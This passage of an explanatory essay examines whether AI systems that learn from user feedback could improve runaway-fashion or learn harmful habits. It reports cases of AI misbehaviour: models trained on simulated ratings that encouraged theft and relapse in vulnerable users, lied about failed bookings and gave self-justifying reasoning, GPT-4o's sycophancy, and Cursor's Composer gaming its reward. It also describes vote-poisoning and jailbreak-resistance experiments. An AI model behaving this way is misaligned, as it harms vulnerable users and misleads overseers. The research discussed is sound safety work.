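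Real people are less consistent than a simulated user, so these figures are probably optimistic. Still, it makes sense that so few exchanges are enough. If the model can already write at length or briefly, casually or formally, and for beginners or experts, the user is choosing among eight combinations, which takes three bits of information. New skills need more data. According to the essay on learning on the job, one user's sessions provide too little data to make a model more capable by changing its weights, so working products learn one thing from all their users. Its example is Cursor's Tab feature, which uses over 400 million requests a day to learn which suggested edits people accept.

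### A model that writes its own lessons

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own training material. Their method, SEAL, was developed at MIT and has two nested loops.

In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes statements that follow from it. The software trains the model on these statements, which changes its weights, and then tests it with questions about the passage, which the model can no longer see. In the outer loop, the software tries several sets of statements for each passage, picks the set that led to the best answers, and trains the model to write statements like those.

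Without the passage, the original model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the bare passage raised that to only 33.5%, and adding the model's own statements raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of the outer loop, accuracy reached 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% achieved with statements by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. So the model learned both facts and the skill of turning a text into good study notes. That skill carried over to training on 200 passages at once, where accuracy reached 43.8%.

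SEAL's other result, 72.5% on puzzles from the reasoning benchmark ARC, comes from a very small test. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule. The model chose training settings from a menu instead of writing its own lessons. Earlier researchers had put the menu together, with options such as rotating the example grids or training for longer. SEAL's researchers used only puzzles that this small model could solve with the best settings known, 11 for training and 8 for testing. Those settings, chosen by humans, scored 100%. The model proposed five sets of choices for each of the eight test puzzles, and 29 of the 40 (72.5%) led to a correct answer, up from 20% before the outer loop. It had become much better at choosing training settings for a certain kind of puzzle, which is a useful skill but little evidence of how well it reasons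 in general.

Users played no part in either experiment. Every passage came with questions and reference answers, and every puzzle had a known solution. People chatting with an assistant seldom provide these, so a company would have to build the tests itself or have the model write them. In both this study and a later one, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), the model controls only the training data and settings, and the procedure that changes the weights stays fixed. The later study points out that a system could in principle rewrite any part of itself.

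### What new learning can erase

A model uses the same weights for many tasks, so changing them to suit new examples can damage an older ability. If the new data contain no law questions, nothing in the training penalises the model for getting worse at law. Researchers have known about this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, since at least 1989.

When Zweiger and colleagues trained a model on one passage after another, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse, although its performance never collapsed completely. Kleine Buening and colleagues' imitation experiment also shows that training on a narrow or poor set of examples can make a model lose abilities it had before, though in that case the quality of the answers it imitated was part of the problem.

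Developers can reduce forgetting by, for example, mixing old examples into new training or confining the changes to a small adapter. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does both while updating a model in use. The model had to keep following complicated rules while a second model tried to talk it into breaking them and adapted as it improved. The system kept recent attempts and trained the model on them repeatedly. With the best training method, which is related to the one for follow-up messages, the share of attacks the model withstood rose from 27.2% to 75.2%.

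For comparison, the researchers left the weights alone and put past examples in the context window. That version ended at 24.1%, slightly worse than with no examples. It also lost more of its earlier success, an average of 8.9 percentage points compared with 4.2 for the model whose weights changed. Evidently, forgetting can also occur when a model learns from text in the context window. But all 100 scenarios were of the same general kind, and the scores came from an automatic checker rather than users. Fallah and colleagues therefore measured skill at one task and how well it lasted. Their scores don't show whether the model got worse at other subjects, such as history or programming.

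With one of the training methods, reusing old attempts for up to 25 updates helped, but reusing them for 50 made training unstable.

A network that keeps training can also lose some of its ability to learn new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that neither problem is universal. Common training techniques reduce loss of plasticity considerably, and some researchers believe it arises mainly in experiments that switch abruptly between tasks. In real use, tasks may change more gradually, as a company's projects do.

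Forgetting makes it harder for a system to become more capable in general by learning from its users. A coding assistant might improve every month at the work its customers bring while getting worse at everything else. A company that tests it only on that work would not notice the decline.

### When a useful skill is also a dangerous one

Pacchiardi and colleagues imagine a coding system that helps a security researcher with legitimate work and, as a side effect, becomes skilled at exploiting software flaws to attack programs. They did not measure whether this happens.

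It is plausible because the useful and dangerous skills are so close together. To repair a flaw, someone has to find it and understand how it could be triggered, and security researchers often write a working attack to prove that a flaw is real. An assistant that gets better at repairing flaws has therefore learned much of what an attacker needs, without having to transfer skills between distant fields.

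Improvement in one field can also carry over to another. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a finding that including computer code in a model's original training text improves its reasoning in ordinary language. But that training uses far more data than a stream of customer conversations provides. In the experiments on learning from users' messages, the gains outside chat and instruction-following were small and inconsistent, and some scores fell.

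The effects of much more experience are still a matter of conjecture. The essay on learning on the job predicts that models will improve in fields next to those they trained in, then in the fields next to those, until their skills extend far beyond what developers taught them. According to the blog post on learning from scores, this sort of training doesn't generalise far. The evidence so far fits the second view better, but it comes from small, short experiments, which would miss a long series of modest steps.

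It also matters whether users bring out a dangerous skill the model already has or teach it a new one. If the frozen model already has most of the skill, a few kilobytes of feedback might be enough to make the skill usable. Testers could check for this before release by training a copy directly on exploit tasks, and Pacchiardi and colleagues note that testers already examine versions with extra training. But if researchers invent techniques after release and teach them to the assistant as they work, no test of the released model could have revealed the resulting skill.

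A company could test the hypothetical case with three copies of its assistant. One would stay frozen, one would learn from sessions with security researchers, and one would learn from the same number of ordinary programming sessions. The company would remove the tendency to refuse from all three, so that the results reflected ability rather than willingness. It would then test them on unfamiliar exploit tasks in a sealed environment. If only the copy trained on security sessions did better than the frozen copy, the company could keep those sessions out of the training data. If the copy trained on ordinary programming also did better, excluding security sessions would not be enough, because the assistant would be picking up the dangerous skill from ordinary programming too.

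## Whether improvement from user input can feed on itself

The gains that Kleine Buening and colleagues found outside chat were small, but most came from a single round of training on old conversations. A deployed system would go through many rounds. If a coding assistant improves, it may attract customers with harder problems, and it may learn more from those problems than from earlier ones. How far the system could move from the version that testers examined depends on whether such gains fade, continue or grow.

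### Open-ended improvement

Many systems improve for a while and then level off, but *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that goes on producing new things without end. In the paper's definition, a system produces a series of "artifacts", such as aircraft designs or successive versions of a program that plays Go. An observer studies each one and tries to predict those still to come. The system is open-ended for that observer if the series is both novel and learnable.

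To make this exact, let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting artifact *T* after seeing the artifacts up to time *t*, and let E stand for an average over chance. The series is novel if a harder artifact always lies ahead. For any *t* and any later *T*, there must be some *T*′ after *T* with

E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

The series is learnable if seeing more of it always helps. For any *t*′ between *t* and *T*,

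E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

A television showing random static soon stops being novel, because the viewer has learned all there is to know about static. If someone keeps switching it to a different, arbitrary kind of noise, every switch is a surprise, but the series isn't learnable because the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

By this definition, an assistant can improve for years without being open-ended. Suppose it repairs slightly more of the same kind of bug every month. After a year, a programmer can predict the next version well. The assistant would be open-ended if it kept producing techniques she could not have foreseen but could understand after studying its earlier work.

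Even a rich training environment may not keep producing novelty. AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, had 25 billion task variants to practise on, and software chose the ones the agent could learn most from. According to Hughes and colleagues, the novelty began to level off after about a month of training because the range of tasks and the size of the agent's network were limited. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, kept finding strategies that defeated even people who had studied its earlier ones, but it could only play Go.

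Hughes and colleagues argue that language models trained on a fixed body of text are not open-ended, because an observer who had learned what the text contains would eventually stop being surprised. They acknowledge that the data are not really fixed, since developers retrain these models on new data, including conversations with users. Learning from users removes one obstacle to open-ended improvement, but the conversations would still have to contain enough new material. Most requests to fix a program, for example, resemble thousands of earlier ones.

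### How gains compound

The loop through users has three links. A better system attracts more people and harder tasks, their use produces more informative data, and training on the data improves the system again. The letter *k* can stand for the size of each cycle's gain as a fraction of the previous one. If the first cycle adds 2 points to some measure of capability, the total after *n* cycles is

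2 × (1 − *k*ⁿ) / (1 − *k*), or simply 2*n* when *k* is exactly 1.

| *k* | After 5 cycles | After 10 cycles | After 20 cycles | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.7 | 8.9 | 9.9 | approaches 10 |
| 1.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 | keeps rising at the same pace |
| 1.1 | 12.2 | 31.9 | 114.5 | rises faster and faster |

A runaway loop would be hard to recognise early on. With these illustrative numbers, the second cycle adds 1.6 points if *k* is 0.8 and 2.2 points if it is 1.1. On a 500-question test, a model that gets half the questions right can easily score 2 points higher or lower by chance, which would hide the difference.

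The value of *k* can also change over time. It could be above 1 while a company fixes obvious faults and fall below 1 afterwards, so progress would speed up and then slow down. Shrinking gains don't always lead to a ceiling. If the gains were 2 points, then 1, then two-thirds, then a half, and so on, the total would grow without limit, though it would take 83 cycles to pass 10 points.

The choice of measure also affects the estimate of *k*. On a test marked out of 100, a model's gains must shrink as it nears full marks, whatever is happening to its abilities. A company that wanted to know *k* would need a scale whose maximum is well above the model's scores.

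### Measuring the loop

Economists have a quantity much like *k*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) breaks a feedback loop into links and gives each link an elasticity, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the loop, and if that is above 1, progress speeds up without further outside help.

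In one of the loops that Cunningham and colleagues describe, more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more data, which makes the AI more capable. Suppose, as an invented example, that a 1% rise in capability brings in 3% more revenue and so 3% more data, while 1% more data raises capability by only 0.1%. The loop's strength is then 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, which is below 1, so the loop fades. Cunningham and colleagues do not estimate this loop, and they found almost no figures on what AI companies spend on data. The loop also covers more than learning from users, since a company can pay contractors to write examples.

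The main experiment by Kleine Buening and colleagues doesn't give a value for *k* either, because it measured a first gain but not a second. A company could measure *k* by releasing an improved model, collecting a new round of conversations with it, training on those in the same way, and comparing the two gains. It would have to keep the model size and computing power constant. Otherwise, it might attribute progress to user input that came from a larger model or more computing power.

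### What weakens the loop

The most basic reason for gains to shrink is that a system learns from its mistakes, and a better system makes fewer. If complaints fall from 2% of ratings to 1%, the average information in a rating falls from 0.14 bits to 0.08. Users could make up for this by bringing harder tasks, but many will not. Someone who uses an assistant to tidy spreadsheets has no reason to start asking it for new statistical methods just because it gets better at tidying.

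Noise in user feedback becomes a bigger problem as real complaints become rarer. Suppose 1 user in 200 presses thumbs-down by mistake. If the assistant fails in 10% of conversations, under 5% of complaints are mistakes. If it fails in 0.5%, about half are, even if every user with a real grievance complains.

Over-optimisation means pursuing a reward so far that it no longer tracks what people wanted. An early version of an assistant may earn more approval by fixing bugs properly. Once it does that well, the easiest way to earn more may be to write a more confident explanation. Approval then keeps rising while the quality of the repairs stays the same, and a company that calculated *k* from approval would think the loop was still improving the assistant.

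Users also have trouble judging work better than their own. A programmer can see that her page no longer crashes, but she may not be able to tell a good database design from an excellent one that will prevent problems in three years. If she approves of both equally, the assistant can't learn the difference from her approval. Experts can keep the improvement going longer, but they are a small share of users. The definition of open-endedness includes the same limit. Hughes and colleagues point out that once people can no longer understand what a system produces, it is no longer learnable for them, and therefore no longer open-ended.

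Forgetting reduces the gain from each cycle, because part of the training in later cycles may go to relearning what earlier ones erased. Mixing in old examples helps, but a system with more to remember needs more of them.

### What could strengthen it

Using results that software can check avoids several of these problems. A program passes or fails its tests regardless of what the user thinks of the explanation, and the tests work just as well on a repair that no user could have written. But tests have gaps, and a model trained hard enough to pass them may find those gaps.

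A system can also set its own practice. AlphaGo learned by playing against itself. The rules determined who had won, and every improvement also produced a stronger opponent, so the practice never became too easy. Language models can do something similar outside board games. Hughes and colleagues describe Voyager, an agent for the video game Minecraft, in which a language model proposed a sequence of tasks and wrote programs to carry them out. It stored the programs that worked and used them to build more complicated skills. The model's weights did not change. A system with customers could use the requests it failed during the day to choose what to practise overnight. It would then learn mostly from the practice, and users would mainly influence what it practised.

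Pooling lessons from many copies lets them all learn from rare events. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 sessions, a customer who runs 50 sessions a week would see it about once in 38 years, whereas it would occur about ten times a day in a product with a million daily sessions. But pooling mainly makes each gain larger. It raises *k* only while the pool keeps growing or the tasks keep getting harder, and the number of users must eventually stop growing.

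All of these are easiest to arrange in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and a machine can generate as many exercises as needed. If *k* exceeds 1 anywhere, it will probably do so there first, and an assistant's progress in programming would then be a poor guide to its progress in giving legal or medical advice.

### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, argued in their 2025 paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI should rely less on what people have already written. *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), a page by the Canadian AI institute Amii about a talk by Sutton, describes the change they foresee as a move beyond learning only from human data, towards systems that learn on their own from their interactions and observations. If a system learns from the results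 of its actions, human judgement no longer caps what it can learn.

Hughes and colleagues had offered a related argument a year earlier. They wrote that developers may soon run short of high-quality text, and that existing text seldom records how people made their discoveries. They compared the alternative to relying on such text to the scientific method, in which a researcher proposes an explanation, tests it and uses the result to choose the next experiment. No one could collect all those results beforehand, because each experiment depends on the result of the last.

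Much of the experience available to an AI product comes from its customers. According to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, between 30% and 50% of an AI company's computing power goes to running models for users, and the models learn almost nothing from that use. A model can find out what people in real offices use it for, and which mistakes it tends to make there, only by working in those offices.

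The same essay also gives the best reason to doubt that this will be quick. According to the essay, models in training learn from examples about a millionth as efficiently as people do. In programming, developers make up for this by giving a thousand agents identical copies of a project and comparing the results. It is easy to check whether an Amazon order went through, but Amazon would block a thousand agents sent through the same checkout. Training agents to build a business is harder still, because the result may take years and nobody can replay those years with one decision changed to see whether it mattered.

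According to the essay, AI companies are mostly betting on a different approach. They train models on millions of simulated tasks with checkable results, hoping to produce a general problem-solver that can learn any job within a single session. If that works, there would be little need to change a model's weights while it is in use. The essay expresses doubt that the training will generalise that far, partly because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, remarked that models may do worse on long texts if they trained on shorter ones, but it acknowledges that this may be reading too much into the remark.

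Another problem is that a system free to explore all of mathematics could spend its time on obscure theorems. Hughes and colleagues say that how to steer such a system without stifling it is still unsolved. Customers would help steer it, since they bring problems that somebody wants solved.

Silver and Sutton's case for learning from experience is strongest in fields such as programming, where results are quick and clear and the system hardly needs a user's opinion. Users have the most to teach about work whose results are slow and disputed, but learning from experience is hardest there. Conversations with users are therefore less likely than automatic tests to drive a runaway loop of improvement.

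### The other loop: AI systems that do AI research

Most worry about runaway improvement concerns machines that design better machines. I. J. Good, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could do this and that there would then "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". In the modern version, a model helps researchers find better ways to train models, and the next model is better at helping them. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, though people disagree about how strong the feedback must be to count.

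This loop doesn't require learning from users. It could also have wider effects than learning from users does, because a training method that needs half the computing power helps with every subject, while a model mostly learns about payments software from a conversation about payments software. But each round ends in a new model that the developer can test before release.

The loop driven by user input is easy to confuse with the one driven by revenue, because users provide both. Their payments buy chips that help train the next model, so a popular product may improve faster than its rivals without learning anything from its users. Cunningham and colleagues also include the revenue loop in their model, but they expect such economic loops to be slower.

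They made a rough estimate of the research loop in three steps:

1. Research effort and the efficiency of training methods had each been tripling every year, so they assumed that a 1% increase in effort yields about 1% more efficiency.
2. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore make research about 15% more productive, since 1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15.

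To see how close this was, Cunningham and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Engineers at Anthropic have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded. The researchers think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, so the true return was probably lower still. They also think the return has been rising, and an average over the whole period would hide a recent jump.

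AI may also run out of easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare a research agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and cite several observers who think agents have so far made only the easy improvements. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the economists list other possible bottlenecks, including data and computing power. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

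Anthropic reported in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers and did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi concluded from the October prospectus for the company's planned public share sale that closing this loop is the core of Anthropic's business plan.

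Anthropic went further in an amended prospectus made public on 2 November, writing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", as quoted by thezvi. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) explains that this estimate is about future models. It also reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The second figure measures the volume of code, and progress need not have increased by the same factor. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a report by TechCrunch, adds that Anthropic had not found any current model to be past the threshold, though it was still evaluating data. The company also admitted that it had not always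 noticed past accelerations immediately.

A company has reasons to describe its progress favourably to investors, but this statement appeared alongside warnings that development could outpace safety work, which are unlikely to attract them. Meeting the threshold also would not show that the loop sustains itself, because AI could double the speed of research at Anthropic while each further improvement to the AI added less than the one before.

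Progress in automated research could still change what users can teach AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system built to do well on narrow research benchmarks might discover methods that let models learn from few examples and update their weights while in use. If a company adopted such a method, *k* for learning from users could rise sharply, even if the company's earlier measurements had shown the gains fading.

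## What users teach a system, by approval or on purpose

Learning from users can change how a system treats them, even if it never makes the system much more capable. In experiments by Kleine Buening and colleagues, 50 exchanges were enough to adapt a model to one simulated user's taste in summaries. Training of this kind reinforces whatever people approve of, which is sometimes bad for them.

### Why approval can reward harm

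When a developer trains a model on user ratings, the only record of an answer's quality is which button the user pressed. Ratings usually match quality, except when a user enjoys hearing something untrue, can't see what the assistant did, or hasn't yet felt the consequences. Feedback gaming means raising users' ratings without serving users better. A model can do this without planning to, because its answers vary at random and training makes the highly rated variants more common.

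Suppose 2% of an assistant's users are vulnerable, meaning they reward replies that harm them, such as encouragement to keep gambling. A harmful reply gets a reward of 1 from these users and −1 from everyone else. A good reply gets 0 from vulnerable users and 1 from everyone else.

| How the assistant behaves | Score from the 98% | Score from the 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always replies well | 1 | 0 | 0.98 |
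| Always replies harmfully | −1 | 1 | −0.96 |
| Harms only the vulnerable | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

A company tracking the average score would see it rise from 0.98 to 1.00 and conclude that the assistant had improved slightly. The average barely changes because vulnerable users are rare. But training works on individual conversations, and in each one with a vulnerable user, the harmful reply scores a full point higher than the good one.

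To collect that point, the assistant has to tell who is vulnerable. Let *p* be the probability that a user is vulnerable, given what they have written so far. A harmful reply then scores *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, and a good reply scores 1 − *p*. The harmful reply scores higher when 2*p* − 1 > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above two-thirds. The odds start at 1 to 49 and have to exceed 2 to 1, so the assistant needs a clue that is more than 98 times as common among vulnerable users as among others. People tell chatbots a lot about themselves, and weaker clues can combine. Three independent clues, each five times as common among vulnerable users, would be enough.

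### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced this effect in a working model, and the 2% figure comes from their experiment. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, and other language models played the users. The training repeated one cycle:

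1. The current version of the model holds conversations with simulated users.
2. The model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The software treats the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training makes replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the rejected ones less likely.
5. The new version starts again at step 1.

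The researchers stopped when ratings levelled off and examined the version with the highest ratings, since a developer would probably release that one. They tried four settings:

- In therapy-style conversations, users describe a temptation, such as drinking or theft, and want support for giving in to it. The trained model encouraged them.
- In the booking setting, users ask for a flight or a restaurant table and the booking tool fails. They can't see the tool, and they tend to mark the assistant down if it admits the error. The trained model claimed that the booking had gone through, carried on as if nothing had happened, or talked the user out of booking.
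- In the advice setting, users wonder whether to try something risky, such as smoking. Those who go ahead have a good experience and may then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The trained model left out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead.
- In political conversations, users ask questions that reveal their opinions. The trained model agreed strongly, even with extreme views.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work to sell, and wanted to be told the risk was okay. The trained model praised the plan, described the theft as a loan and told her how to keep colleagues from noticing. Versions of Google's Gemma 2, including one with 27 billion weights, developed the same kinds of behaviour.

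Not everyone in a therapy-style conversation would reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues divided these users into two groups. Profiles in the first group suggested that the user was gullible and dependent on the chatbot, while profiles in the second suggested that the user made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the others properly. Security researchers call behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue a backdoor. An attacker usually has to plant a backdoor, but this one arose from ordinary training.

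A profile that hints at gullibility makes vulnerable users easy to identify, so the researchers also tried other cues, with half the users vulnerable. In one version, the only difference was the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to target people who liked red even faster than it had the gullible. In another, users had no profiles and both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could judge them only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others. Mistakes at that rate would lose the model far more approval if 98% of users were ordinary, and Williams and colleagues expect the ratio to change with the mix of users.

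The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, and it almost always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good. They acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect what produced an answer, but an overseer who relied on it would have found well-meaning explanations.

### Safeguards that helped and safeguards that backfired

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent this. One was to mix examples of safe behaviour into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harm in the therapy setting fell only slightly, but the model did better on safety benchmarks, so it looked safer than it was.

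The other was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often reduced harm, though none of the four versions tested worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the trained model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to discourage people from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Such a remark is harder to recognise as gaming than a false confirmation. In the therapy and political settings, the filter detected much of the harmful behaviour, but the model could still learn it from borderline conversations that the filter didn't remove.

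Standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after training. The model that targeted 2% of users in the therapy setting scored the same on them as the original. General benchmark questions seldom contain the cue that triggers the behaviour. Another model could identify the more obvious harm by reading conversations like those used in training, but only the developer has such conversations.

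### How much this shows about real users

The simulated users were language models following instructions about what to reward. The researchers also made the booking tool fail every time and made bad decisions lead to pleasant experiences. The experiment therefore shows what training does with such ratings, but not how often people give them. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority would be enough. Their 2% result supports this, but they showed it only in the therapy setting.

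Repeating the experiment on real people would be expensive, and hard to justify if the conversations involved addiction or violence. Williams and colleagues cite a safer study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. They also point out that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This suggests the training may have played a role, but nobody has shown that it caused those conversations.

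Real ratings give some support to the basic assumption. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude, concentrating on those with "disempowerment potential", which could leave people with a distorted view of reality, or with judgements and actions that are not really their own. Users rated these conversations more favourably than average, and the pattern was similar across subjects. The ratings cover whole conversations, so they don't identify which reply pleased the user or whether a better reply would have pleased them more. The incentive Williams and colleagues simulated therefore probably exists, but the analysis doesn't show that any company's training has followed it.

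### The GPT-4o episode

OpenAI says it did train on such ratings for an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter people, feed their anger and doubts, and urge them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI edited the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

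The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and new ways of using feedback and memory. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It also says user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and so probably made the shift worse. Memory made flattery worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

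OpenAI therefore partly blames the ratings, and calls this an early assessment. It does not describe an experiment that removed only the ratings, so their share of the blame is unknown. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said more simply that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It also said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If 2% of them were vulnerable in the sense of the example, that would be 10 million people.

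Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's usual evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the release checks included no test for flattery, and OpenAI decided to trust the users' reaction. That reaction was a poor check for flattery because the training had rewarded the model for winning approval, so users could be expected to like the new version whether or not it had improved.

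GPT-4o resembles the retrained copy in the example of the three coding assistants. The episode supports the objection that the danger lies in learning from users at all, however often the system is updated. It also shows the value of keeping an old version, because OpenAI was able to go back to one within days.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor, the code-editor company, trains its Composer model on user reactions far more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint, turns their reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs a set of tests and, if nothing has become significantly worse, releases the new checkpoint to users.

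A technical reason for the speed is that training works best on sessions the current model produced. According to Jackson and colleagues, training on sessions from an older version is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it still helps.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. The share of the model's edits that stayed in people's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor's post doesn't give the number of users or the margin of error. The gains may well be real, because programmers have good reasons to delete code that doesn't work. But the first two measures depend on what users notice, so they could also improve if the model got better at hiding its mistakes.

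Jackson and colleagues report two cases of feedback gaming. In one, Cursor's model Composer had to read files and run commands by issuing requests in a set format, known as tool calls. Cursor at first left sessions with invalid tool calls out of training. Training therefore discouraged honest attempts that failed but never discouraged invalid calls, and Composer began to produce them on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those sessions as failures.

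In the other case, Composer learned to ask for clarification instead of attempting risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid being penalized for a bad edit by asking the user a question. Asking is often sensible, but the reward didn't limit how often Composer did it, and the share of sessions with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through its monitoring and changed the reward.

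The post acknowledges that cheating is a bigger risk when a model learns from a live product, but argues that it is also harder to sustain. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. Real users, the post says, are "less forgiving" because they are trying to get something done, so each attempt to cheat helps reveal a problem, much as a bug report would.

This argument is reasonable for failures that users can see. A programmer notices when the assistant keeps asking questions and never edits her code. Even then, her annoyance did not correct the model by itself, because the reward didn't capture it, and Cursor's staff had to fix the reward. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes similar corrections during training. Engineers saw other conspicuous habits, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments or using no tool except the terminal, and added rewards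 to change them when needed.

The argument fails for harm that users can't see. Suppose a programmer asks for a page where customers can upload documents. The assistant writes one that works but also lets any customer open another customer's files. She tests it with her own document and is satisfied. The response was fast, she keeps the edit and she doesn't complain, so it counts as a success on all three of Cursor's measures. Composer typically gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, whereas someone might discover the flaw a year later. Jackson and colleagues expect that longer tasks will bring rarer but clearer feedback, because people will judge a finished result. That would help with faults that are visible by the end of the task, but not with the flaw in the upload page.

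The post reports no such case, and security tests might catch one before release. But the customers whose files leak don't rate the assistant. When a gambler thanks a chatbot for its encouragement, the gambler's family gives no feedback either. Real users make cheating harder only when the person giving feedback also notices the damage.

Cursor's retraining pace also affects how quickly gaming could develop. Williams and colleagues saw harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training. Five rounds would take two and a half years at a company that retrains every six months, and 25 hours at Cursor's fastest pace. The comparison is rough, because a round at Cursor may change the model more or less than a round in the study did.

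### Tay, and how much it learned

Some users set out to teach a system bad behaviour. The usual example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016. Users quickly got it to post antisemitic and other abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline in less than 16 hours, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a collection of case studies from the University of Texas. Microsoft had advertised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". It explained the offensive messages by saying, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (Fortune, 2016).

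Both statements suggest that trolls trained Tay to be racist, but the evidence for this is weak. Tay had a function that made it repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me", which involved no learning. The Verge searched more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets and found that many of the worst were copies of what users had typed, according to a passage reproduced by Zeus News.

Some of Tay's messages were not direct copies. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". An article in the AI Incident Database treats this reply as a sign that Tay had absorbed language from trolls and was using it unprompted. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, a sceptical blog post, calls it a strained example of bad learning and attributes it to the repeat function. Ethics Unwrapped describes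 another exchange, in which a user suggested a conspiracy theory about the 11 September 2001 attacks and Tay soon tweeted it as fact. That looks more like learning, but Tay may only have been echoing a recent message.

To settle this, someone would have to ask the same questions of a copy of Tay that had never interacted with the trolls. If the copy gave the same strange answer about Gervais, the answer must have come from the way Microsoft built Tay. Microsoft published no such comparison at the time. Its executive Peter Lee admitted a "critical oversight" that had left Tay open to this attack, but Fortune (2016) noted that he did not say what it was. Tay is therefore weak evidence that attackers can change a chatbot's later behavior, though it is good evidence that some people will attack a public chatbot as soon as they can.

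### Poisoned votes

Recent experiments give better evidence that they can. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied poisoning, which means planting harmful material in whatever a system learns from. Their attacker has no special access and can only write requests and vote on the answers. The attacker phrases a request so that the model sometimes produces a false claim, then approves the answers that contain it. When the developer next trains on users' votes, the model becomes more likely to repeat the claim, even in response to quite different questions.

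A few hundred interactions were enough to make a model assert facts about an imaginary animal. The same method also got models to produce false financial news and insecure code. The experiments used two open models with about 7 billion parameters each and did not target a real product.

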